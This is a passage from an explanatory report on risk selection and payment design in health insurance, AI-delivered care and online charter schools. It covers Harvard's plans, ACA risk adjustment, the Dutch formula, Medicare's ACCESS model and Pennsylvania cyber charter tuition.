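Cutler and Reber (1998), in *Paying for Health Insurance*, studied the health plan choices of roughly 10,000 full-time Harvard employees. Harvard offered a generous Blue Cross plan with a wide choice of doctors, and five health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which cost less but restricted the choice of doctors. Each plan had to accept any employee who wanted it, at the same price as any other employee.

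Harvard had always paid more towards the generous plan than towards the others. In 1995, facing a deficit in its benefits budget, it began to contribute the same amount whichever plan people chose. A single employee on a mid-level salary then paid $1,152 a year for the generous plan, up from $555, and an average of $421 for an HMO, up from $277.

Two unions representing about 3,000 staff held out until 1996, so their members served as a comparison group. The table shows how much more a family paid for the generous plan than for an HMO, in 1995 dollars, and the share of families who chose the generous plan.

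| | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost, staff on the new terms from 1995 | $519 | $1,017 | $2,167 |
| Share in the generous plan | 25% | 21% | 14% |
| Extra cost, union staff on the new terms from 1996 | $519 | $522 | $2,167 |
| Share in the generous plan | 11% | 11% | 4% |

Harvard's decision caused the first increase, but the second came almost entirely from changes in premiums. People who left the generous plan after 1994 were four years younger on average than those who stayed, and the plan lost money in 1995. Blue Cross then raised the plan's family premium from $6,238 to $7,251, while the average HMO premium fell slightly.

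More healthy people left in response. According to Blue Cross's records, those who left at the end of 1995 had cost $1,893 each that year, 29% less than the $2,648 for those who stayed. Based on age alone, the gap would have been about 9%. If Harvard had adjusted its contributions only for age, most of the difference would probably have remained.

By 1996 the plan's share of all staff had fallen from about 20% to 8%. It lost money again, and Harvard and Blue Cross agreed not to offer it in 1997. One of the HMOs, also run by Blue Cross, closed at the same time. It had cut its premium in 1995 to compete and lost money. It then raised the premium by 16%, and two-thirds of its members left. Those who left had used 23% fewer services than the HMO's average member.

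Harvard still gained overall, because insurers competed harder and accepted lower profits, which reduced premiums by 5–8% of what Harvard and its staff had been spending. Cutler and Reber put the loss from selection at 2–4%, mostly the value of the wider choice of doctors that people gave up. Harvard could have compensated those people out of its savings. For society as a whole, though, nothing offset the loss, because the lower premiums only moved money from insurers to the university.

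The estimate of the loss depends on how much less an HMO spends on the same patient. Cutler and Reber assumed 10%, which implies that a single employee should have paid about $200 extra for the generous plan, close to the old price. If HMOs saved much more, the old subsidy was too high and some of the departures were sensible. In *Death Spiral or Euthanasia?*, Pauly, Mitchell and Zeng studied another large employer and found that risk-adjusted contributions made no discernible difference to selection against its most generous plan. They suspected that in some supposed death spirals, workers were just leaving plans that few would have wanted at their true cost. The spending gap at Harvard is good evidence that selection raised the premium there, but the plan might have shrunk anyway.

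Harvard replaced it with an option to see doctors outside the network. Three HMOs sold this option at a price tied to that of their basic plan. About 7% of staff chose plans with the option in 1997. Because the price was tied, these staff did not pay extra for being sicker than their colleagues.

### How the marketplace transfers work

The Affordable Care Act has required insurers to accept every applicant in the individual market since 2014. Insurers can vary the premium by age, area and tobacco use but not by health, and they can charge the oldest adults at most three times as much as young adults.

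After each year, CMS estimates what each plan's members were likely to cost, given their age, sex and diagnoses. It compares this with what the plan could charge people of those ages for that level of cover. In simplified form, the calculation is:

payment per member = (relative expected cost − relative permitted premium) × 86% of the average premium

Both relative figures are ratios to the state average, and the premium is the state average premium. If the result is negative, the insurer owes that amount. The 86% leaves out administrative costs, which do not depend on how ill the members are. Total charges equal total payments in each state, so the scheme needs no tax money.

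Suppose two insurers, A and B, have equal numbers of members of the same ages and offer the same benefits. The average premium is $6,000 a year, of which $840 covers administration and $5,160 covers care. A's members cost 20% less than average and B's cost 20% more.

| Per member | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | $4,128 | $6,192 |
| Administration | $840 | $840 |
| Premium needed without transfers | $4,968 | $7,032 |
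| Transfer | pays $1,032 | receives $1,032 |
| Premium needed with transfers | $6,000 | $6,000 |

Without transfers, B would have to charge $2,064 more than A for the same service, and its healthier members would start to leave, as they did at Harvard. The transfers remove this gap, so A can undercut B only by working more efficiently.

In 2025, 557 insurers took part in risk adjustment. *Insurers owe $11.2B in 2025 ACA risk-adjustment charges* (Becker's Payer Issues, 2026) reports that Blue Shield of California received the largest payment in the individual market, about $1.4 billion. According to the *Summary Report on Individual and Small Group Market Risk Adjustment Transfers* (CMS, 2026), charges and payments together amounted to 11.0% of premiums in the individual market, so about 5.5% of premiums moved between insurers. The quarter of insurers with the lowest claims paid an average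 of 13.2% of their premiums, and the quarter with the highest claims received 15.5%.

These figures show that the money moves in the intended direction, but not that it fully compensates insurers with sick members. In 2025, only 23.4% of people in the individual market had any of the diagnoses that count in the formula. For most of the others, the formula bases expected cost mainly on age and sex, so an insurer can still profit from attracting those who rarely see a doctor.

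### Oscar's growing charge

Oscar Health, a New York insurer founded in 2012, built its business around an app and its own software. It had 2.04 million members at the end of 2025. Its annual results listed $2.59 billion in transfers owed and $56 million it expected to receive (Oscar Health, 2026). Premium revenue after transfers was $11.47 billion, so the net amount owed was about 18% of premiums before transfers, up from 14% in 2024.

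This amounts to about $1,240 per member. With the same premiums and no transfers, Oscar would have made about $2.1 billion before tax in 2025 instead of losing $437 million. The size of the charge indicates that Oscar recorded much less illness per member than its competitors did. Its members may have been healthier, or it may have recorded a smaller share of their illnesses.

Oscar attributed the loss mainly to a sicker market, which increased its charge, and to its own members using more care than the formula compensated for. A sicker market can raise an insurer's charge even if its own members have not changed. If the average risk score rises by 5% and insurer A's score stays the same, A's members look healthier by comparison, and its charge rises from $1,032 to about $1,229. A has already fixed its premium for the year, so it cannot recover the difference.

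But CMS reports that the national average score rose by only 1.32% in 2025. In the example, a rise of that size would increase the charge by about 5%, while Oscar's charge grew by more than a quarter as a share of premiums. The average score in Oscar's states may have risen more than the national average, or its new members may have been unusually healthy.

Oscar raised its rates for 2026, but its membership still grew. It had 3.4 million members in February, and its market share in the areas it serves rose from 17% to 30%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Oscar posts $443M loss in 2025* (2026). By the end of June, membership had fallen to 2.96 million, still 46% more than a year earlier. Fierce Healthcare's *Oscar Health hikes 2026 outlook* (2026) reports net income of about $1 billion for the first half of the year.

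Oscar Health (2026) reported that transfers took a higher share of its premiums in the first quarter than a year before. The company still made money because it had more members, charged higher rates and spread its fixed costs more widely.

American insurers look more profitable in the first half of the year, however, because many patients pay their own bills until they reach their deductible. Oscar's summer forecast for the full year implied an operating loss of at least $400 million in the second half. TraderZeitung's *Rentabler Wachstumskurs* (2026) reports that Oscar made a profit of $0.49 a share in the third quarter, where forecasts had pointed to a loss of $0.20. CMS will not calculate the final transfers for 2026 until the middle of 2027.

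### Bright's unpaid bill

Bright Health, another technology-based insurer, grew quickly in the same markets and left them at the end of 2022. It owed $1.9 billion in transfers for that year. CMS's *Updates on the Unpaid 2022 and 2023 Benefit Year Risk Adjustment Charges* (2026) records that Bright paid about $1.5 billion at once and agreed to pay the rest over 18 months.

Its Texas company went into liquidation in November 2023, which ended the agreement there. Its Illinois company finished paying in January 2025. CMS gave the Colorado and Florida companies another 18 months and later waived the interest. After paying $129.1 million in March 2026, those two companies still owed $142.7 million, due by September. The Texas company owed $89.6 million. Friday Health Plans, which collapsed in 2023, had paid only 6% of its $780 million charge for 2022 by March 2026.

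These debts hurt the insurers that the transfers are meant to protect, because CMS can pay them only what it collects. Where Friday defaulted, insurers with sicker members will share whatever the liquidators recover. Those insurers had paid for their members' care and set their premiums expecting to receive the transfers.

The timing of the transfers makes such defaults more likely. Premiums arrive every month, but CMS calculates the charge only after the year has ended, and it did not publish even its interim report for 2025 until March 2026. A growing insurer with healthy members therefore holds large sums that it owes its competitors. In 2025 Oscar made a loss, but its operations brought in $1.09 billion in cash and its unpaid transfers grew by $1.03 billion. Oscar had more than $5 billion in cash and investments to pay what it owed. An insurer that has spent the money on growth may have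 to recruit more healthy members to pay last year's charge out of this year's premiums. Regulators could prevent this by collecting estimated charges during the year or by requiring insurers to set the money aside.

### Does the formula punish young and efficient insurers?

Smaller and newer insurers have long complained that the formula favours established ones, partly because of records. An established insurer knows which of its members have diabetes and can remind their doctors to record it each year, while a new insurer has to find out. The formula uses diagnoses from the same year, whereas Medicare's uses those from the year before, so a new insurer doesn't need old records. But it may have fewer staff to search for diagnoses. If its members were as ill as other insurers' members but incomplete records lowered its score by 5%, it would wrongly pay $258 per member in the example above.

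Insurers with young members have a weaker case. The formula accounts for young people's lower premiums. But the law doesn't let premiums rise with age as steeply as costs do, so young adults still usually cost an insurer less than their premiums. The transfer takes back this gain by design.

The complaint about efficiency is partly right. If insurer A finds a cheaper way to treat its members, its charge stays roughly the same and it keeps the saving. But CMS calculates the charge from the state's average premium, so the charge overstates how much a very efficient insurer gains from having healthy members.

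Suppose a small insurer can treat any patient for 30% less than its competitors, and its members, like A's, are 20% cheaper than average. Per member, it spends $2,890 on care, $840 on administration and $1,032 on the charge, a total of $4,762. With average members, it would spend $3,612 on care and the same $840 on administration, and pay no charge. That total is $4,452, so having healthy members leaves it $310 per member worse off. It can still charge well below the $6,000 market price, but it would do even better with sick members, because the payment it received for them would exceed the extra cost of their care.

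An insurer that used AI to make care much cheaper would be in the same position. The distortion might even be useful, because it would encourage the most efficient insurers to seek out ill people. But it would be of little benefit to a company whose software can treat only simple cases, and that company would still pay a charge based on its competitors' costs.

New Mexico Health Connections, a non-profit insurer, challenged the use of the average premium in court. It won in 2018 but lost on appeal in 2019. The main argument for using the average is that charges and payments then balance exactly. If CMS used each insurer's own premium, insurers with low prices would pay in too little to compensate those with high prices, and someone would have to cover the shortfall.

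The insurers were right about administrative costs, because before 2018 the formula used the whole average premium, including the part that paid for offices and billing. In the example, A would have paid $1,200 per member instead of $1,032. It would have needed a premium of $6,168 to break even, while B would have needed only $5,832. The 14% reduction removed this penalty on average. An insurer with lower overheads than its competitors still keeps that saving.

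### The Dutch formula

Since 2006 nearly everyone in the Netherlands has had to buy basic health insurance from a private insurer. The law fixes the benefits, and insurers must accept every applicant. They must also charge everyone in a plan the same premium, so a 25-year-old pays as much as an 80-year-old. Without risk adjustment, insurers would therefore profit from risk selection even more than in the American marketplaces.

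Dutch insurers receive money from a national fund instead of paying each other directly. Employers and the self-employed pay income-related contributions into the fund, which gives each insurer the predicted cost of its members minus a standard premium. If the standard premium were €1,800 and the formula predicted costs of €7,000 for a 70-year-old, the insurer would receive €5,200. For a 25-year-old with a predicted cost of €1,000, the fund would deduct €800 from what it owes the insurer for other members. This avoids much of the risk of default that Bright created, because the fund already holds the money.

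The formula began with characteristics such as age and sex and now includes several signs of illness. For example, an insurer receives an extra payment for diabetes if a member regularly takes insulin. The member generally needs about half a year's supply of a drug to qualify, so an insurer gains nothing from a single prescription. Insurers also receive extra payments for members with hospital diagnoses from the previous year, and for those with very high costs several years in a row, because past spending captures some illnesses that drugs and diagnoses miss.

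Even so, the payments do not match everyone's costs. Dutch researchers linked the formula's predictions to health surveys and found that people who described their health as poor or reported long-term illnesses cost more than insurers received for them, while people in good health cost less. Because the formula is right on average, a large loss per person in a small group is balanced by a small gain per person on everyone else. If a fifth of the population cost an average of €500 more than the payment, the rest would cost an average of €125 less.

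An insurer could use these gaps without refusing anyone basic cover. People can accept a voluntary deductible of up to €500, on top of the compulsory €385, in return for a lower premium, which appeals mainly to those who expect few bills. An insurer can also sell several versions of the same basic cover and advertise the cheapest to students. Open enrolment doesn't apply to supplementary insurance, which covers things like dental care, so insurers may turn applicants down. Because most people buy both kinds of cover from the same company, someone who fears refusal may hesitate to switch insurers.

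There is much less evidence that Dutch insurers deliberately act on the gaps than that the gaps exist. A cheap plan with few hospitals under contract might be a way to attract healthy people, a way to bargain for lower prices, or both. Van de Ven and colleagues warn of a kind of selection in which insurers neglect care for an unprofitable disease. This would leave few traces in the data, because no insurer has to refuse anyone and patients cannot choose a service that nobody offers.

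### Sharing high costs after the fact

A payer can also compensate insurers after the year ends, based on what they actually spent. Cutler and Reber suggested that Harvard might do this for costs above $25,000 per person, because a tenth of patients account for nearly 70% of medical spending. In the American marketplaces, a pool funded by a levy on all insurers reimburses 60% of any member's costs above $1 million. An insurer with a member who costs $1.5 million gets back $300,000.

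Such a high threshold protects small insurers from bad luck but does little to stop selection, because neither patients nor insurers can predict most bills above $1 million a year ahead. A lower threshold covers more of the people whose high costs are predictable but weakens insurers' incentive to control spending.

Suppose a Dutch patient costs €90,000 a year and the formula pays €40,000. The insurer loses €50,000, so it would benefit if the patient left. If the fund reimbursed 75% of costs above €50,000, the loss would fall to €20,000. But if the insurer then found a way to treat the patient for €80,000, it would keep only €2,500 of the €10,000 saved.

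Newhouse (1996), in *Reimbursing Health Plans and Health Providers*, described this as a trade-off between efficiency in production and selection. A fixed payment gives an insurer a strong incentive to cut costs, including by avoiding ill people, while full reimbursement removes the incentive both to cut costs and to avoid ill people. Cutler and Reber concluded that the best system would probably combine a payment based on predicted costs with partial reimbursement of the highest actual costs.

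The Netherlands began with such a mixture in 2006, when its fund reimbursed insurers for a large part of their actual spending. The government withdrew most of this support over the next decade as the formula improved. Insurers then had more reason to bargain with hospitals, but they also stood to lose more on any group that the formula underpaid. Van de Ven and colleagues' proposal to share only the costs of the most expensive patients would restore some protection against those losses.

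Basing payments on past spending causes a similar problem, but with a delay. Suppose an insurer buys an AI monitoring service for patients with heart failure, and it reduces the yearly cost per patient from €20,000 to €12,000. At first the insurer keeps the €8,000 saving. Once the patients no longer count as having persistently high costs, the payment it receives for each of them might fall by €6,000, leaving it only €2,000 a year, less the price of the service. A payment based on the diagnosis would continue after the treatment had worked, but it would also encourage upcoding.

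## AI care paid for by Medicare, and free AI health advice

American Medicare's ACCESS test (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions) gives a company its full payment only if enough of its patients improve. In the Netherlands, by contrast, an insurer that pays for better care can lose part of the saving, because the payments it receives fall along with its patients' costs. ACCESS began on 5 July 2026 and will run for ten years. It covers long-term illnesses, so companies can't make their money from minor complaints such as coughs and rashes, but they can still prefer patients whose blood pressure is easiest to lower.

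ACCESS does not require AI, but its payment rates are low enough to give new companies a strong reason to automate, according to *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a non-profit that evaluates health technology. Many other people ask free chatbots about their health, which involves no public money. How either kind of AI affects an ordinary practice depends largely on how the practice earns its income.

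### What ACCESS pays

Only people in traditional Medicare can join. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the yearly rates until the end of 2027.

| Track | Who qualifies | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early heart and metabolic disease | People with high blood pressure, or with two of: abnormal cholesterol, obesity (or overweight with a large waist), prediabetes | $360 | $180 |
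| Advanced heart and metabolic disease | People with diabetes, moderate chronic kidney disease or diseased arteries | $420 | $210 |
| Muscle and joint pain | People in pain for more than three months | $180 | None |
| Mental health | People with depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 |

These amounts include the patient's 20% share, which a company may waive if it does so for everyone. Medicare's part of the $420 is $336. Medicare pays $28 a month for six months and withholds the other $168 until the year is over. Other providers bill Medicare separately for drugs, laboratory tests and scans.

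A company receives the full amount if at least half of its patients meet all the targets that apply to them. If 40% do, it receives 80% of the payment. This reduction cannot exceed half the payment, but CMS can expel a company that performs too badly. A second penalty applies if more than a tenth of patients start similar treatment elsewhere, such as physiotherapy for the same back pain. CMS imposes only the larger of the two penalties.

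Most targets depend on where the patient starts. A patient whose systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) starts at 160 must reach 145 or less, while one who starts at 140 must get below 130. A patient with diabetes must bring HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, below 7.5% or reduce it by one percentage point.

### Who has joined

In April CMS (2026) listed more than 150 organisations that it had accepted, most of which had never served Medicare patients. The list includes the AI doctor company Doctronic, the weight-loss companies Noom and Weight Watchers, Verily (a health company that grew out of Google), kidney clinics and hospitals. Acceptance did not guarantee that an organisation would take part. Payerchin (2026) reports in *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* that the number accepted had reached 160 by September. Fierce Healthcare's *A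 deeper dive into the ACCESS Model* reports that companies disagree about whether the rates are high enough.

The April list gives little sign that companies are avoiding the track for sicker patients. More than 100 organisations chose both the early and advanced heart and metabolic tracks, 14 chose only the early track and five chose only the advanced one. Doctronic, Weight Watchers and the wearable-device maker WHOOP are among the 14. Their choice may reflect sensible caution about what their services can do, but it still selects patients on that basis.

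CMS will expand ACCESS in 2027 to cover chronic lung disease, addiction and help with quitting tobacco (Vaidya, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*, 2026). It is also writing to Medicare members about the programme, according to a notice from NCPA, the association of independent pharmacists (*CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS*, 2026). The letters could reach people the companies' own advertising would miss.

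There are no results on patients' health yet. The first patients finish their year in July 2027, and companies then have until early September to report final readings. They can report success in the pain and mental health tracks from January. There also seem to be no published figures on how many people have enrolled or how ill they are.

### Patients who are easy to improve

Within a track, Medicare pays the same for every first-year patient, but some patients are much more likely to meet their targets than others. A person with a blood pressure of 132 needs to lower it by three points, while a person at 160 needs to lower it by 15. For weight, someone just under the limit for obesity only has to stay under it, while someone well above it has to lose 5% of their weight.

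Patients with more illnesses have more targets. In the advanced track, a patient with kidney disease alone must meet two, for blood pressure and weight, while one who also has diabetes and high cholesterol must meet four. If each target has an independent 80% chance of being met, 64% of patients with two targets will meet them all, compared with only 41% of patients with four. A company that treats only patients with four targets would lose about 18% of its payment, even if its care were equally good.

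Some patients will improve whatever the company does, because blood pressure goes up and down and depression often lifts without treatment. To earn the first-year rate for a patient with depression or anxiety, a company generally has to enrol someone who scores at least 10 on a standard questionnaire. It therefore enrols people when they feel bad, and many of them would have felt better a few months later anyway. The company doesn't have to look for such people, since they are the most likely to sign up.

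The payment rules create two more openings. In the heart and metabolic tracks, a company earns the full first-year rate for a patient referred by another clinician, even if every reading is already on target. When a patient moves to a different company, the new company can earn the first-year rate again, much as GP at Hand received a premium for new patients. But two companies could not profit by exchanging the same patients every year, because a company earns the higher first-year rate only for someone it has not treated in that track within the past two years.

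The value of selecting patients depends on the cost of care. Suppose an easy patient in the advanced track has an 80% chance of meeting the targets and a hard patient has a 30% chance. With human staff, the easy patient costs $150 a year and the hard one $300. With software doing most of the work, they cost $20 and $40. Suppose also that the company waives the patients' share.

| Patients | Meet all targets | Medicare pays | Surplus with staff | Surplus with software |
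|---|---|---|---|---|
| All easy | 80% | $336 | $186 | $316 |
| Half easy, half hard | 55% | $336 | $111 | $306 |
| All hard | 30% | $202 | −$98 | $162 |

A company that relies on staff gains $75 per patient by replacing a mixed group with an easy one. The software company gains only $10, and it profits even with only hard patients. Cheap AI could therefore weaken the motive for selection in ACCESS, provided that the software helps hard patients as much as staff did. If it helps only easy patients, the company will fall below the 50% threshold if it takes too many hard ones.

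### The rules against choosing patients

The starting-point targets are the main safeguard. CMS correctly states that they reduce the incentive to avoid people who are far from healthy readings. Without them, the person at 160 would have to lower their reading by more than 30 points instead of 15. The 50% threshold also helps, because a company in the example could fill 60% of its places with hard patients and still receive full payment. CMS plans to raise the threshold in later years, which would leave less room for these patients.

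Once a patient has enrolled, CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* allows a company to remove them only in limited circumstances, such as when they move away or stop responding. Patients who leave by choice or lose touch still count as failures, so a company gains nothing by driving out someone who isn't improving. But this gives it more reason to be careful about whom it enrols.

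The rules on admission are weaker. Companies must treat all of a patient's conditions that fall within a track, and they need CMS's approval for any medical exclusions beyond the standard ones. But the application rules contain no general duty to accept every eligible person, although the agreement each company signs may add conditions. Companies can also advertise directly to the patients they want. Even if they had to accept everyone eligible, an app could still appeal mainly to people who are comfortable with apps.

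CMS will adjust for risk when it publishes each company's results, but not when it pays the company. A company that does well with very ill patients could look good in the public directory and still earn less than a competitor whose patients are easier to treat. Adjusting the 50% threshold for the number of targets per patient would be a modest correction, but it would also give companies a reason to record more conditions, as Medicare Advantage plans do.

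The more direct equivalent of upcoding here is to make patients' initial measurements look worse. Blood pressure readings must come from a device that transmits them automatically, and each must be an average of at least three measurements. But patients can report their own weight, and the scores for pain and mood come from their answers. Even a company that doesn't intend to cheat could measure people at their worst at the beginning and at their best near the end.

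To measure how much of the improvement the program causes, CMS will randomly refuse about one applicant in ten in the first year and use them as a control group. They will keep all their usual care. Because everyone in both groups asked to join, the groups should include the same share of people who would have improved anyway. The comparison will not show who never applied, and it does not affect payment. If 55% of a company's patients met their targets and 45% would have done so without the company's care, Medicare would pay the full $336 for each patient, or $3,360 for each additional success.

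### Choosing practices in shared-savings programmes

Accountable care organisations (ACOs) could also profit from selection. These are groups of doctors and hospitals that receive part of the saving when their Medicare patients cost less than a benchmark. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth* that ACOs returned a record $2.5 billion to Medicare in 2025 and that CMS wants more providers to join.

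An ACO can change its costs by changing its members. Suppose the benchmark is $12,000 per patient and a practice has 1,000 patients who cost $11,500 each, for reasons the benchmark does not capture. An ACO that recruits the practice shows a saving of $500,000 without changing anyone's care, and gains $250,000 if it keeps half.

The argument about AI is that an ACO could use better forecasts to decide which practices to recruit and which to drop. It could also use them to choose patients. Medicare usually assigns people to an ACO based on where they get most of their primary care. An ACO could therefore use software to find healthy people who rarely see a doctor and invite them for a check-up, after which they would count as its patients.

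Nobody seems to have measured whether AI has had this effect. Researchers who have studied selection by ACOs without AI disagree about its size. Markovitz and colleagues found in 2019 that clinicians with very costly patients were more likely to leave the programme, and that its apparent savings disappeared after accounting for these departures. In *Savings or Selection?* (2020), McWilliams and colleagues found that selection explained little of the early savings, but warned that later changes to the benchmarks had made selection more rewarding.

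ACOs have been slow to adopt other technology. PHTI cites a survey of 276 organisations with ACO contracts, only a third of which used digital tools for opioid addiction. But software that analyses claims needs no cooperation from doctors or patients, so it may spread faster than software that treats people.

ACOs can also gain from ACCESS. CMS expects ACCESS payments to have no effect on the main ACO calculations in 2026 and 2027, according to its *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*. If an ACO refers a patient to an ACCESS company and the patient then avoids a hospital stay, the ACO can share in the saving while Medicare alone pays for the service. This rewards useful referrals, but it could also reward an ACO when the programme as a whole costs more than it saves.

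### The Peterson institute's proposals

PHTI based its proposals on a workshop in May 2026 with health systems, insurers, technology companies, investors, academics and federal agencies. Some participants stood to gain from higher payments for AI, but they agreed that the price of AI care should fall over time and that simply adding AI to existing fees would raise spending.

Under payment per visit, a practice loses income when software replaces visits, and it can bill for far more work when software makes each visit quicker. Capitation avoids both problems, but PHTI considers its incentive to adopt AI too weak, because a practice must pay for the software and retrain its staff before it saves any money. The practice also has trouble telling which tool produced the saving. By contrast, capitation readily attracted Babylon, a new company. Capitation may be a stronger incentive for a company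 that can recruit its own patients than for a practice that has to change how it treats its existing patients.

PHTI proposes three principles:

- Payers should pay for clinical AI only if it improves on the care that people would really have received without it, through better health, lower total cost or easier access.
- They should pay for results, and withhold part of the money or lower the price to prevent overuse.
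- Rates should start high enough to encourage early users, then fall as costs drop and evidence builds up.

The first principle would give some protection against selection if payers compared whole populations, including people the AI service did not attract, rather than users alone. The proposals include no risk adjustment of payments. Without it, if the third principle lowers the rate to the cost of treating an easy patient with software, providers will lose money on patients who still need staff. Workshop participants similarly warned that lower rates could lead providers to use AI only for patient groups where it is profitable.

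PHTI accepts that payment for outcomes will not suit all care. High blood pressure has an agreed measure and effective treatments, but a primary care patient may have several illnesses and several doctors, which makes it hard to tell who deserves credit for an improvement. The patients who fit the new payments least well are therefore often expensive to treat.

### Three ways to lose simple visits

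The imaginary practice with 10,000 patients can show how AI affects the doctors who treat everyone else. Each healthy patient visits twice a year. Each visit costs £40, and half of that is overhead that the practice cannot cut quickly. In this example, 1,000 healthy patients start using AI.

In the first situation, the patients register with an AI service, which then receives the public payment for them. The practice loses its flat £160 for each patient but saves only £40, so it is £120 worse off per patient, or £120,000 in total. The public payer spends the same as before.

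In the second case, the healthy patients stay registered but take half of their problems to a free chatbot. The practice still receives £160 for each of them and has 1,000 fewer visits to provide. This frees £20,000 worth of staff time, which the practice can use for ill patients. The pool loses nothing, because the healthy patients still contribute to it.

In the third situation, the practice earns £50 per visit and nothing for registration. Losing the same 1,000 visits cuts its income by £50,000 and its costs by £20,000, so the practice is £30,000 worse off, although the payer saves £50,000.

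| What happens | Practice's income | Practice's costs | Effect on practice | Payer's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment follows the patient | −£160,000 | −£40,000 | −£120,000 | No change |
| Capitation; patient uses a free chatbot | No change | −£20,000 | +£20,000 | No change |
| Payment per visit; patient uses a free chatbot | −£50,000 | −£20,000 | −£30,000 | −£50,000 |

The third loss grows as chatbots take over more simple visits, because the profit on those visits covers the £6 loss on each complex one. If chatbots took all 12,000 simple visits, the practice would lose £120,000 a year on the remaining 20,000, before overhead. The payer could raise the fee for complex visits and still spend much less than before. In the second situation, the payer doesn't need to change anything, though it might be tempted to cut capitation because doctors appear less busy. A cut of £2 per patient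 would take back the whole £20,000.

ACCESS most resembles the third situation. Its patients keep their ordinary doctors, who continue to bill for each service and lose income only if visits fall. Medicare partly compensates them by paying about $30 each time they review an ACCESS company's update, up to roughly $100 per patient a year. But a practice that joined ACCESS itself could not bill for ordinary visits by the patients it enrolled. PHTI therefore expects the programme to speed up the use of AI mainly among newcomers.

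### Who asks AI, and whether they still see a doctor

The second situation helps the practice only if chatbots replace visits. Suppose each of the 1,000 patients asks a chatbot ten health questions a year. If one answer in ten leads to a visit that would not otherwise have happened, that adds 1,000 visits a year, and the practice gains nothing. A cautious chatbot that often recommends an appointment could easily have this effect.

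Young adults are the most likely to use chatbots. A Pew Research Center survey in early 2025 found that 58% of American adults under 30 had used ChatGPT for any purpose, compared with 10% of those aged 65 and over. In the same survey, about half of college graduates had used it, compared with 18% of people who had not gone beyond high school. The health research organisation KFF found in 2024 that 17% of adults, and 25% of those under 30, consulted chatbots about health at least once a month.

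Age is a poor guide to how ill the users are. In a survey of about 2,400 Americans that the Journal of Medical Internet Research published in 2024, people who used ChatGPT for health information were younger than those who didn't, but used emergency departments and urgent care more. Nearly half of them used ChatGPT to decide whether they needed to see a doctor. Some may be expensive to treat, or may have no regular doctor to ask.

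The volume of questions has grown since those surveys. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health care, and that about 70% of health conversations took place outside normal clinic hours. OpenAI's figures don't show whether these conversations replaced appointments or covered questions that nobody would have taken to a doctor.

There seems to be no good estimate of how chatbots affect the number of visits. The Swedish finding that more than half of young adults' app consultations were extra is only a rough guide, because those patients spoke to doctors who could prescribe. Extra conversations with a chatbot cost the health service nothing unless they lead to an appointment or a test. A fair test would randomly give some people access to a health chatbot and count everyone's visits, including those for serious illnesses they might otherwise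 have ignored.

### Complex patients

Recent results suggest that AI can diagnose difficult cases, so its users may not be limited to patients with simple problems who are inexpensive to treat. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, tested an AI system on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The system had to choose its own questions and tests, and its best version diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly. A group of 21 experienced doctors averaged 20%, although they had to work without colleagues, books or search engines.

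There is also some evidence on AI treating illness over time. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu and colleagues at Google, 2025), actors played patients over several visits, and specialists rated the AI's treatment plans at least as highly as those of primary care doctors. PHTI cites a randomised trial with real patients, in which software helped doctors treat high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease. These complex patients' blood pressure fell more than the control group's, but the doctors made the decisions. PHTI's example of AI that works largely alone is a 24-week pilot of lifestyle coaching with no control group.

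Patients can also have trouble using the software. Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what was wrong in ten invented medical situations. The language models identified a relevant condition 95% of the time on their own, but people using them did so in only about a third of cases, no better than people who used whatever source they liked. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting the facts from users, but someone who is confused, deaf or very tired will still find it harder to provide them.

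Some patients also need in-person care. For safety, CMS's heart and metabolic tracks exclude people with severe heart failure, advanced kidney disease or moderate to severe dementia, as well as frail people over 80. The pain track also excludes people at high risk of falling. ACCESS can therefore take on people with diabetes and kidney disease and still leave the frailest to ordinary practices. Babylon had few patients with diabetes or kidney disease.

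As AI improves, the dividing line may therefore come to be between patients a service can treat through a screen and those it can't, rather than between simple and complex diagnoses. Payment by diagnosis would largely not reflect this difference.

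## Online charter schools in Pennsylvania and AI-taught schools

Online teaching, like online medical care, suits some people much better than others, and American states have paid for it for more than twenty years. Pennsylvania has 14 online charter schools, called cyber charters, with roughly 60,000 pupils in total. Like all charter schools, they are independently run and free to families. When a child joins one, the local school district must pay the tuition directly to the cyber charter, its competitor. The rate depends on what the district spends on its own pupils, most of whom are taught in ordinary classrooms, rather than on the cost of teaching a child online.

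### How a district works out the tuition

A district takes its total budget, subtracts certain items and divides the rest by the number of pupils who live there. According to testimony published by the Pennsylvania House Democrats, the district subtracts costs that charter schools do not have, the cost of services it must provide to them anyway, and items for which they receive separate public money. Government Technology, a magazine about public administration, reports that the biggest deductions are for building maintenance and transport. Michael Whisman, whose company does the billing for many cyber charters, objects that cyber charters also pay for buildings and transport.

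Each of Pennsylvania's 500 districts has one payment rate for ordinary pupils and another for those in special education. The Keystone, a local news site, reports that the rates range from $6,975 to $25,150 for ordinary pupils and from $18,329 to $60,166 for special education. A cyber charter can therefore receive up to $18,175 a year more for one ordinary pupil than for another in the same online class. It could profit by recruiting according to address, without knowing anything else about the children.

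For example, a district with 5,000 pupils might have a budget of $100 million. It subtracts the $15 million it spends on special education and $25 million for other permitted items. Dividing the remaining $60 million by 5,000 gives an ordinary rate of $12,000 per pupil.

For a child in special education, the district pays the cyber charter the ordinary rate plus an addition. According to a summary by Reach Cyber Charter School, until the state changed the rule in its 2024–25 budget, the district calculated the addition by dividing its special education spending by 16% of its total number of pupils, regardless of how many were actually in special education. For example, if a district had 5,000 pupils and spent $15 million on special education, it divided that sum by 800, which made the addition $18,750. With an ordinary rate of $12,000, the full rate was $30,750. If the district actually had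 1,000 pupils in special education, it spent only $15,000 extra on each of them but paid cyber charters an extra $18,750 per pupil, a quarter more.

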